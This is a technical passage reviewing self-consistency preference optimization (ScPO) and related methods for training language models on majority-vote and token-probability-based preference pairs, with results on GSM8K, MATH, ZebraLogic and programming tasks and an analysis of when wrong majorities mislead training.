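The weight depends only on the size of the lead. If 24 had received the four votes and 30 the three, the pair would have been a right answer over a wrong one, with the same weight of 0.375. A split of seven to one gives 0.75, the highest possible weight when eight responses are split, and a split of four to four gives zero. When all the responses agree, there is none to reject. Prasad and colleagues therefore drew eight more responses at a higher temperature to find rejected ones.

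### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They avoided the instruction-tuned version because its developers may already have trained it on the gold answers to these problems. Before this training, the base model's greedy accuracy was 41.17% on GSM8K and 14.46% on MATH.

They compared ScPO with three other methods. The first paired the responses that ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, scored highest and lowest. The second was LMSI, from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which trains on majority-answer responses and has no rejected ones. The third was IRPO with gold answers. The table gives greedy accuracy after each round.

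| Training | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model pairs | 48.67 | 50.11 | 18.06 | 18.08 |
| LMSI | 53.53 | 56.71 | 16.78 | 16.96 |
| ScPO, no gold answers | 61.03 | 63.91 | 17.36 | 19.72 |
| IRPO with gold answers | 61.41 | 64.29 | 18.64 | 20.32 |
| ScPO, labeled and unlabeled problems | 63.61 | 66.64 | 19.88 | 20.48 |

On GSM8K, ScPO raised accuracy by 19.86 points in the first round and by a total of 22.74 points over two rounds. The paper's results section reports the two-round total as the gain from a single round.

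ScPO scored within a point of IRPO on both test sets, which suggests that the vote can replace gold answers on these problems. The comparison isn't entirely even, because ScPO also trained on model-written problems that IRPO did not have. The fairest comparison is the first round on GSM8K, where both methods used only problems from the original training set and scored 0.38 points apart. *Better, Faster* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different self-training method on Qwen2.5 models. Replacing gold answers with majority answers made the results slightly worse, but the models still gained 6.14% on average.

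The mixed variant beat IRPO by 2.35 points on GSM8K but by only 0.16 on MATH. It used the same gold-answer pairs as IRPO and added pairs chosen by voting on model-written problems, so the difference measures what those extra problems contributed.

Majority-vote accuracy stopped rising sooner than greedy accuracy. On GSM8K, ScPO's Maj@8 was 71.49% after the first round and 71.11% after the second. The starting Maj@8 is uncertain because the paper gives both 51.80% and 58.80%. Training makes the samples agree more, so voting corrects fewer errors. A third round added only 0.30 points of greedy accuracy on GSM8K and 0.04 on MATH.

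### Smaller gains from stronger starting points

Prasad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K accuracy rose from 43.14% to 64.22%, and MATH accuracy from 15.70% to 23.20%, slightly above the 22.86% that IRPO reached with gold answers. The starting scores come from prompts without worked examples. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports 56.7% on GSM8K for the same base model with eight examples in the prompt. The two evaluations may differ in other ways, but a better prompt seems to give well over half of ScPO's GSM8K gain without any training. Much of what the model learned was probably how to lay out a solution and state its answer in the expected form.

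Models that already follow instructions gain much less. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested its own version of the agreement rule, with five responses per problem and pairs refreshed during training. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After |
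|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.5 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 91.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 34.3 |
| MATH, hardest level | 22.6 | 25.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |

The gains are small, and the larger ones are mostly on the harder sets. On GSM8K, a vote over eight responses from the Llama model before this training scored 89.6%, so training closed about a quarter of the gap between greedy decoding and voting. Jang and colleagues also point out that voting on answers, like filtering for correctness, ignores the reasoning behind them.

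### Logic puzzles

ZebraLogic was a harder test of training without answers, because only its test puzzles are public, and their solutions are not. Prasad and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B on those puzzles and on reworded versions of them. Each answer is a grid, and two responses agree only if every cell matches. Agreement was so rare that they sampled sixteen responses per puzzle and required only two matching grids in the first round.

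With ScPO, the share of puzzles solved rose from 11.6% to 17.0% after one round and 18.1% after two. LMSI reached 16.8% in two rounds, and one round of training on reward-model pairs gave 11.3%, slightly below the starting score. Most of ScPO's gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while on hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. The share of individual cells filled in correctly fell from 47.6% to 45.2% in the second round.

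The trained model solved more puzzles than Llama-3 70B, a much larger model that solved 17.2%. But Llama-3 70B had not been trained on the test puzzles, as the smaller model had, and the experiment had no separate set of puzzles to measure how well the improvement carries over to new ones.

### What the weight adds

To isolate the weight, Prasad and colleagues trained on the same pairs with every weight set to 1.

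| Round and weight | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, Maj@8 | MATH, greedy | MATH, Maj@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all weights 1 | 58.53 | 69.07 | 15.92 | 25.34 |
| Round 1, vote-based weights | 61.03 | 71.49 | 17.36 | 25.70 |
| Round 2, all weights 1 | 62.62 | 69.90 | 18.74 | 25.58 |
| Round 2, vote-based weights | 63.91 | 71.11 | 19.72 | 24.58 |

The weight raised greedy accuracy in all four comparisons, by 2.50 and 1.29 points on GSM8K and by 1.44 and 0.98 on MATH. However, majority-vote accuracy in the second round on MATH was a full point higher without the weight, which contradicts the paper's claim that the weighted loss is better in every case. The benefit may shrink in the second round because the threshold is higher, which leaves mostly pairs with large leads and similar weights.

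Setting every weight to 1 also makes the average update larger, which could account for part of the difference. Giving every pair the average vote-based weight instead would separate the effect of update size from the effect of weighting some pairs more than others.

Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, tested a similar weight on programming. They drew fifteen programs for each task, ran them on the same inputs, and scored each program by the average share of programs that gave the same output. The program with the highest score became the chosen response, and its score became the pair weight. Compared with plain DPO on the same tasks, the weight added 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 points of average accuracy on three models, with each figure averaged over three runs.

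Choosing the tasks mattered about twice as much. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks where the programs disagreed somewhat but not too widely. Training on all the tasks, still using the weight, lowered scores by 1.8 to 2.2 points.

Test-time reinforcement learning, which adapts a model to test problems by using the majority answer as the label, can also make use of the vote share. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built several pairs for each problem and trained on them with a variant of DPO. When the majority is weak, their loss concentrates on the pairs that the model already ranks in the same order as the vote. DPO's own weighting factor is small for such pairs, so the update tends to be more cautious. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tying this caution to the vote share gave 45.8% on AMC23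 and 73.3% on MATH-500, compared with 42.0% and 72.3% for a fixed setting. They also show that drawing more samples makes the vote steadier but cannot correct a wrong majority.

### Votes compared with a reward model

To see why reward-model pairs did worse than ScPO, Prasad and colleagues used gold answers to check how often the reward model, ArmoRM, and the vote each ranked a right response above a wrong one. ArmoRM reversed the order more often than the vote on all three datasets, and a reversed pair trains the language model to make a right response less likely. The vote produced more ties, but a tie has a weight of zero and so does no harm.

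The difference was clearest on ZebraLogic, where the vote produced 12.3% more correct orderings than ArmoRM. ArmoRM's training data included material from the GSM8K and MATH training sets but no logic grids. A vote needs no such training, so it adapts to any task the model can partly solve.

The experiment gave ScPO some advantages, however. ScPO could skip problems with no clear majority and give less weight to pairs with a small vote margin, while every ArmoRM pair had full weight, even if its two scores were almost equal. Dropping the ArmoRM pairs with the closest scores would have made the test fairer. ArmoRM also led on MATH after the first round, by 0.70 points on Llama-3 and 1.30 on Llama 3.1, and ScPO overtook it only in the second. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, pairs from other reward models did about as well as right-over-wrong pairs, so ArmoRM's poor results are weak evidence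 about reward models in general.

### Training on the majority answer alone

Huang and colleagues' LMSI used the same vote two years before ScPO. It draws 32 responses to each question, keeps all those that reach the majority answer, and fine-tunes the model on them with supervised training. In the invented pool, it would train on r4 to r7, which are all wrong, and discard the rest.

Huang and colleagues applied it to PaLM-540B, a large Google model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single response per problem, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a vote over several responses. Most of the gain came from training on the written reasoning. When they trained the model to give only the majority answer, without reasoning, single-response accuracy reached only 61.6%. Training on questions the model had written itself gave 66.2%.

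Comparing LMSI with unweighted ScPO shows roughly what the rejected response adds. After two rounds on GSM8K, LMSI scored 56.71%, unweighted ScPO 62.62% and full ScPO 63.91%. Most of ScPO's advantage over LMSI came from training on pairs, and only 1.29 points came from the weight. But on MATH, unweighted ScPO scored lower than LMSI after the first round, 15.92% against 16.78%, and scored higher only after the second.

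Pang and colleagues found that supervised training on chosen responses alone also makes the rejected ones more likely, which is probably why including the rejected response helps. Zhang and colleagues also found that DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on programming tasks. Fine-tuning on only the most agreed-upon programs, without filtering the tasks, lowered the average accuracy of all three models by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Plain DPO on pairs from the same tasks lowered two of the models by 0.8 and 1.5 points and raised the third by 0.2.

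### Voting on test cases for programs

As *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out, majority voting works only where answers can match exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. Two correct programs for the same task rarely have the same text. Jiao and colleagues solved this by voting on what the programs output. Their method, pseudo-feedback preference optimization (PFPO), works as follows:

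1. A language model writes a set of test inputs for the task.
2. The model in training writes many programs, and each program runs on every input.
3. For each input, the most frequent output becomes the expected output. An input and its expected output form a voted test case.
4. Each program gets a pass rate $r$, the fraction of voted test cases on which its output matches the expected one.
5. Two programs form a pair if the better one's pass rate reaches a minimum $\epsilon$ and exceeds the other's by more than a margin $\delta$.

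The minimum has to allow for some failures, because the votes on different inputs can favor different programs. Suppose four programs run on three inputs:

| Program | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Output on input 3 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

The expected outputs are 1, 2 and 4, but no program produces all of them. With a minimum score of 0.6 and a margin of 0.5, A, B and C can each be the chosen response in a pair with D. If the chosen response had to have a perfect score, there would be no pairs.

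PFPO also builds pairs from partial solutions. It samples several completions of each one, averages their pass rates, and applies the same minimum and margin to the averages.

For mathematics, PFPO treats the final answer as a single test case with no input, so a response's pass rate is either 1 or 0. Any response with the majority answer can then be chosen over any response without it. In the invented pool, this allows sixteen pairs, and in twelve of them the chosen response is wrong and the rejected one is right. Both answers in ScPO's pair from the same pool are wrong, so PFPO's rule can do more harm when the majority is wrong.

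Jiao and colleagues tested PFPO on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which they had first fine-tuned on correct programs written by GPT-4o. Its accuracy on APPS, a set of programming problems, was 15.4%. A round of training with the dataset's own test cases raised this to 16.9%, and a round with voted test cases raised it to 17.4%, even though only 62.68% of those test cases were correct. Two further rounds with additional problems raised it to 19.1%.

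The voted test cases did well because there were more of them, about ten per problem compared with five in the dataset. When Jiao and colleagues cut the number of voted cases to match, accuracy fell to 14.8%, lower than before this training. With few test cases, errors in the expected outputs have more effect on each program's pass rate.

In mathematics, they began with a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already trained on GPT-4o's solutions and on pairs labeled with GPT-4o's answers. Five rounds of voting then raised the model's accuracy from 55.0% to 57.8% on MATH and from 86.6% to 89.6% on GSM8K. Jang and colleagues found similar gains for models that could already follow instructions.

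Zhang and colleagues had less success when they ran PFPO on their three programming models. Average accuracy rose from 71.56% to 72.20% on the strongest model but fell from 61.58% to 59.75% and from 34.52% to 33.99% on the other two. They attribute the drops to tasks that were too hard for the model, where most of the programs were wrong and the vote produced unreliable test cases.

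## When sampled answers agree on a wrong answer

Voting can replace gold answers only on problems where a model's wrong answers differ from each other. When the wrong answers agree, a vote-based rule trains the model toward its most common mistake, and nobody can identify these problems without gold answers.

### When more samples help

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability $p$ and the most common wrong answer with probability $q$. Drawing more samples makes the right answer more likely to win the vote if $p$ is larger than $q$, and the wrong answer more likely to win if $q$ is larger. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which answer tends to win. A right answer that the model gives only 20% of the time tends to win if every wrong answer is less common, while one it gives 45% of the time tends to lose to a wrong answer it gives 50% of the time.

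Suppose $p$ = 0.35, $q$ = 0.45, and the remaining 20% is spread over so many answers that none of them ever wins a larger vote.

| Samples | Wrong answer leads | Right answer leads | Neither leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 8 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 32 | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 128 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 512 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that when $q$ exceeds $p$, the right answer wins a vote of $n$ samples with probability at most

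$$\big(1-(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p})^2\big)^n$$

In the example, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.994, so the right answer's chances shrink slowly as more answers are sampled. With $p$ = 0.2 and $q$ = 0.6, the expression is 0.893, and the right answer has less than a 3% chance after 32 samples.

ScPO's pair weight depends only on the lead in the vote, so it reflects none of this. The invented pool, split four, three and one, is a typical draw from the example and has a weight of 0.375. With many samples, the rarest answer's share approaches zero, so the weight rises toward 0.45 even as ScPO becomes nearly certain to choose the wrong answer.

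### How well agreement tracks correctness

Prasad and colleagues report that vote share correlates with accuracy, which supports voting. They measured this with Somers' D, which is the share of comparisons where more votes go with higher accuracy minus the share where more votes go with lower accuracy. It was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. On GSM8K, Somers' D rose from 0.39 with two samples to 0.89 with sixteen.

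However, they computed it only on the most and least popular responses to each problem. An answer that only one sample reached is usually wrong, so a high value mostly shows that the most popular answer is better than the rarest one. The important case for the $p$ and $q$ model is a contest between the two most popular answers, which this correlation doesn't test. In the invented pool, for example, it would leave out all three right responses.

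*RESTRAIN* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On average, the chance that the majority answer was right fell almost linearly as its vote count fell, which is a good reason to weight pairs by votes. But the model can still be consistently wrong on a group of problems without the average showing it.

### How often a wrong answer wins

Li and Long measured the size of that group on MATH-500. They drew nine responses per problem from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen. They stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions that would have reached the right answer. Nine samples are also too few to establish that $q$ exceeds $p$ on any one problem.

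In about three-quarters of these cases, none of the nine sampled answers was right. Correctness filtering would have skipped these problems because no correct response was available to use as the chosen one, whereas ScPO would build a pair from two wrong answers whenever the vote passed its threshold. That may do little harm, since Lee and colleagues found that pairs of two wrong answers still improved their model slightly. In the other cases, 6.6% of all problems for each model, the model gave the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often. These cases are more worrying because, if only one sample was right, its answer is among the rarest and ScPO can pick it as the rejected response.

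### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether extended reasoning changes how spread out a model's wrong answers are. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns a long chain of thought on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without it. Althoubi drew eight responses to each of 1,171 problems from each of eight model configurations, for a total of 74,944 samples. Half of the samples came from the comparison between modes, which used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with the switch on and off.

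The measure is the probability that two wrong responses to the same problem, drawn at random, give the same answer. If $n$ responses are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, it is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the invented pool, four of the five wrong responses give 30 and one gives 18, so $C$ is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. The table shows the average over problems with at least two wrong responses.

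| Test set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers agreed more often when the model reasoned. But a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the averages with and without reasoning cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 problems with at least two wrong responses when it reasoned and 117 when it did not. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that had at least two wrong responses in both modes. The increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems left, and its median fell only slightly, from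 0.133 to 0.124.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The ten comparisons involve only two models from one family, and many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The effect also harmed voting less than it might seem. Fewer than half the responses were right on 36.9% of problems for models without reasoning and 13.6% for models with it. On those problems, the vote was still right 14.4% and 9.8% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be chance. A developer who builds pairs from a reasoning model should therefore expect fewer wrong majorities, but those that remain may be larger and so pass a threshold more easily. Althoubi studied voting at test time and did not train on the results.

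Althoubi also summarizes a 2026 study by Ding that found a much weaker link between agreement and correctness than Prasad and colleagues did, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That figure is rough because the data came from students' coursework, which didn't record the exact model versions. The questions were also multiple choice, which left few wrong options for the samples to split between.

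### Repeated training on majority answers

Repeated training on the majority answer makes a wrong majority larger, because each update makes the model more likely to give that answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer in reinforcement learning drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this result in practice in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, and rewarded every response whose answer matched the majority. Accuracy on other test sets at first rose as fast as it did when training with gold answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the problems, and then collapsed. By the end, the model wrote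 nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because all the samples agreed. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also used reinforcement learning and found the same rise and fall with majority voting and with several rewards based on the model's confidence. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its correctness, and less on the training settings. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's sampled answers soon agree on every one, leaving training nothing to change.

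Training on a small dataset can still collapse. Wang and colleagues, whose method trains on preference pairs with a variant of DPO, tested five models on six test sets. Two of the 30 runs collapsed, both on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the models had started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%. In one of these runs, the share of samples that gave the majority answer rose toward 100% while accuracy fell to zero. The standard reinforcement learning version of majority voting collapsed in three of the 30 settings, so switching to preference pairs did not remove the problem. Prasad and colleagues ran at most three rounds of ScPO, too few to show whether it would eventually collapse.

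### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

Training on majority answers can work even when more than a quarter of them are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for reinforcement learning. Each update combines the effects of many problems, and wrong labels on different problems mostly push the model in unrelated directions, so their effects cancel out. On five models, the update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from gold labels on the same responses, after correction for sampling noise.

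Whether the errors cancel depends on what they have in common. Flipping 20% of the gold labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the cosine between the update directions with the original and flipped labels to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. Shared errors may also explain the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, since a model that gives the same answer to every problem makes the same error everywhere.

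Training on majority answers can even correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on majority answers for 20 steps and tested it on the hardest MATH-500 problems, which were almost entirely absent from its training data. The majority answer had been wrong on 66 of these problems before training, and it was right on 13 of those afterwards. Gold answers still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples on all of MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority labels. The runs were short and used a single model, and nobody has shown that errors cancel in the same way when DPO trains on pairs.

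The two groups disagree about labels from a frozen copy of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues found that such labels kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels produced far less of the gold update than fresh ones, despite being nearly as accurate. Keeping training stable this way may therefore reduce how much the model learns. ScPO is a compromise, because its labels stay fixed within a round and change between rounds.

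### Thresholds and clear majorities

A minimum vote count helps by discarding problems, but it can't correct a wrong vote. In the example with $p$ = 0.35 and $q$ = 0.45, a threshold of four votes in eight yields a usable pair in about 73% of draws, and the chosen answer is wrong in two-thirds of those. Raising the threshold to six, as ScPO does in its second round on GSM8K, yields a pair in only 11% of draws, and the chosen answer is wrong in 78% of those. A threshold works better over a whole dataset, because most large majorities are right. On MATH, Prasad and colleagues found that raising it from 10% to 70% of the votes widened the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected responses from 18 to 68 points, but eliminated most of the pairs.

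*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, rewarding the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the invented pool, the answer 30 has 50% of the votes but leads 24 by exactly 12.5 points, so it fails. A rule for selecting pairs could drop problems that fail this test. That would remove close contests like this one, but a wrong answer with 60% of the votes would still pass if the runner-up had 20%.

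Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and their full method also penalizes rare answers that the model gave with high uncertainty. With 32 responses per problem, it beat plain majority voting by an average of 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 7.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the 7.7-point gain came from one test set, Minerva, where their method reached 41.6% and plain voting peaked at 14.5% before degrading. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 2.1 points lower with their method than with plain voting.

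Shafayat and colleagues provide the best evidence for dropping problems without a clear majority. They trained on only the third of DAPO's problems with the largest majorities, which can be selected without gold answers. The model kept improving over three passes and did about as well as one trained with gold answers on the full set. Dropping whole problems is a stronger remedy than a threshold on individual pairs because it also keeps the hardest problems out of training, though the model may need practice on those most.

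### Weights and gold answers

Vote-based weights reduce the influence of small majorities, which are the ones most likely to be wrong. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Yan and colleagues used, does the opposite. If a fraction $f$ of the responses match the majority, each of them is reinforced in proportion to $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 2 for a majority of 20% and 0.5 for one of 80%. Results on weak majorities in reinforcement learning may therefore overstate the danger for ScPO. But vote-based weights increase the influence of a large majority even when it is wrong. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test set, and found no significant improvement over a plain vote in any of them.

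Mixing in problems with gold answers gives the model some reliably labeled pairs, but it does not remove the wrong pairs from the other problems. In Prasad and colleagues' mixed variant, more than half of the second-round pairs came from problems with gold answers. This variant beat ScPO without gold answers by 2.73 points on GSM8K and 0.76 on MATH. Prasad and colleagues did not test how few labeled problems would be enough.

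A small labeled set may be more useful for deciding when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on every other test set they tried.

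## Choosing pairs by token-probability consistency

Even with gold answers, checking correctness doesn't determine which right response to pair with which wrong one. *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs by comparing the two responses token by token. Its method, PCPO, labels responses using the gold answer, as IRPO does. It then pairs each wrong response with the right response that shares the most tokens with it, giving more weight to a shared token if the model assigns it a similar probability in both responses.

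Yang and colleagues argue that rules based on correctness or votes neglect the "internal logical coherence" of a response, which token probabilities capture. But their formula and example suggest that the score mostly measures how similarly the two responses are worded.

### How PCPO picks a partner for each wrong response

One round of PCPO goes as follows:

1. The current model writes sixteen responses to each problem, and a program uses the gold answer to split them into right and wrong ones.
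2. For each wrong response, the program keeps the eight right responses nearest to it in edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If there are eight or fewer right responses, it keeps them all.
3. The program aligns the wrong response with each of these candidates and marks the tokens that both contain in the same order.
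4. Each shared token gets a score between 0 and 1, based on the probabilities the current model gives it in the two responses.
5. The program adds up the token scores and divides the total by the number of tokens in the wrong response. The result is the pair's score.
6. The candidate with the highest score becomes the chosen response, and the wrong response becomes the rejected one.
7. Training multiplies the loss on the pair by the same score.

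The edit-distance step is meant to save computation, but with sixteen responses it saves little. It removes candidate pairs only when at least nine responses are correct, which leaves at most seven incorrect ones to pair. The number of candidate pairs is largest, at 64, when eight responses are correct and eight are incorrect, and the step keeps all of them.

Only three responses in the invented pool are right, so all three remain candidates. PCPO would build five pairs, one for each wrong response (r4 to r8), whereas correctness filtering allows fifteen. PCPO doesn't limit reuse, so the same right response could be the chosen response in all five pairs.

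### The token score and the pair score

Let $P_c$ be the probability that the model gives a shared token in the chosen response, given the prompt and everything before the token in that response. Let $P_r$ be the same quantity in the rejected response. The token score is

$$c_t=\exp\big(-\,|\log P_c-\log P_r|\,\big)$$

The absolute value gives the logarithm of the larger probability over the smaller, and the minus sign turns that ratio over, so the score is the smaller probability divided by the larger:

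$$c_t=\frac{\min(P_c,P_r)}{\max(P_c,P_r)}$$

A token with probability 0.9 in one response and 0.45 in the other scores 0.5, and so does a token with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a token that is very unlikely in both responses can still score 1.

If $M$ is the set of shared tokens and $|y_r|$ the length of the rejected response in tokens, the score of the pair is

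$$s=\frac{1}{|y_r|}\sum_{t\in M}c_t$$

Suppose the rejected response has ten tokens and there are three candidates for its partner.

| Candidate | Shared tokens | Token scores | Sum | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | seven of 1, one of 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 5 | five of 1 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 9 | three of 1, six of 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

Candidate A's eighth token is the one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45. PCPO picks A over candidate C, even though C shares more tokens with the rejected response, because six of C's shared tokens are twice as likely in one response as in the other. So the probabilities can change a choice based on overlap alone if they differ enough.

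Dividing by the length of the rejected response affects only the weight, not which candidate wins, because all the candidates for one rejected response have the same divisor. The formula doesn't include the length of the chosen response. Candidate A would score 0.75 whether it had ten tokens or thirty, so a long correct response has more chances to match.

### Two consequences of the formula

No token can score more than 1, so the pair score can't exceed the share of the rejected response's tokens that have a match:

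$$s\le\frac{|M|}{|y_r|}$$

Candidate B shares half of the tokens and scores 0.50, the highest score possible with that overlap, whatever the probabilities. PCPO aligns the tokens with SequenceMatcher, from Python's standard text-comparison library *difflib*. SequenceMatcher also computes a familiar measure of text similarity, twice the number of matches divided by the combined length. For two responses of equal length, this ratio equals the highest PCPO score they could get, and computing it doesn't require a language model.

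The second consequence is that a shared opening raises a pair's score whatever probabilities the model assigns. Each token in the opening follows the same prompt and the same earlier tokens in both responses, so the model gives it the same probability in both, and it scores 1. If candidate A and the rejected response share their first six tokens, those tokens supply 0.60 of the score of 0.75. The probabilities of these tokens also cancel in DPO, so a long shared opening increases the pair's weight but contributes nothing to the DPO part of its update, and only the NLL term trains on the opening.

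Yang and colleagues describe the alignment as finding the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both responses in the same order. According to Python's documentation, SequenceMatcher instead finds the longest unbroken run that both texts contain, then repeats the search to the left and right of it. This can miss some shared tokens when the longest run sits in different places in the two responses.

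By default, when the second text has at least 200 tokens, the function also ignores any token that makes up more than 1% of that text, unless it is next to another match. In a 300-token solution, that covers tokens appearing more than about three times, which would often include digits, equals signs and "the". The pseudocode for PCPO puts the rejected response second and leaves this default on. If the experiments did the same, a pair's score could drop simply because the rejected response reached 200 tokens, regardless of its reasoning.

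### Whether the score measures coherence

Yang and colleagues take a high score as a sign that the text before a token is especially relevant to it, because the token's probability depends on that text. This doesn't follow from the formula, since relevant context would make the token's probability high, whereas the score is high when the probabilities are equal, even if they are low. Coherence is also a property of a single response, but PCPO scores only pairs. The same correct response can score 0.8 when paired with one wrong response and 0.5 with another.

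In their case study, Llama-3 8B answers a question about Maria, who buys 8 DVDs at $15 in Store A, 12 at $12 in Store B and 5 online at $16.99, with 15% off the purchases from the two stores. The model gave two right responses, a and b, and two wrong ones, c and d. Responses a and c open with "Maria bought 8 DVDs", while b and d open with "At Store A, Maria bought 8 DVDs".

| | Wrong response c | Wrong response d |
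|---|---|---|
| Right response a | 0.791 | 0.559 |
| Right response b | 0.525 | 0.793 |

PCPO therefore pairs a with c and b with d, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, rules based on the final answer can't do. But the two right responses make the same calculation in the same order, and both write out the subtotal of $264 before taking the discount. The two wrong ones skip the subtotal and make the same mistake, taking 15% of $120 + $144 to be $45 instead of $39.60. Since the logic of a and b is the same, the gap of 0.27 between their scores with c has to come from the wording.

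Overlap explains only part of that gap. About four-fifths of the words in c appear in the same order in a, and about two-thirds do in b. The rest of the gap presumably comes from unequal probabilities on the shared words. For example, "Maria" is the first word of c but follows "At Store A," in b, and the model need not assign it the same probability in both places. So the probabilities do affect the score, but here they vary with phrasing.

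In another example, a box holds 55 oranges, Deborah's bag holds 11, and Susan puts 35 more into the box. The correct response leaves out Deborah's oranges ("we don't add those to the box yet") and reaches 90. The wrong one includes them ("we need to add those to the box") and reaches 101. Both responses contain the words "add those to the box", which can raise the score even though the correct response leaves that step out.

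The score could even favor responses that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a wrong response misreads the problem in its second step. One right response is sound, and another makes the same misreading but reaches the gold answer through a second error. The lucky response probably shares more text with the wrong one, so PCPO would tend to choose it over the sound one. Yang and colleagues did not check the chosen responses for such false positives.

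The score is better interpreted as a measure of how similar two responses are, based on the model's predictions. After the responses diverge, a shared token scores close to 1 only if the model gives it nearly the same probability in both. A high-scoring pair would then be two responses that are nearly interchangeable except at a few points, one of which may be the mistake. An early mistake usually changes the numbers in every later step, so those tokens can't be matched between the responses. PCPO therefore probably gives the most weight to pairs where the mistake comes late, as it does in the DVD problem.

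### The loss and how it compares with IRPO and ScPO

The loss has the same form as ScPO's, with the pair score in place of the lead in the vote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PCPO}}=s\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}\right)$$

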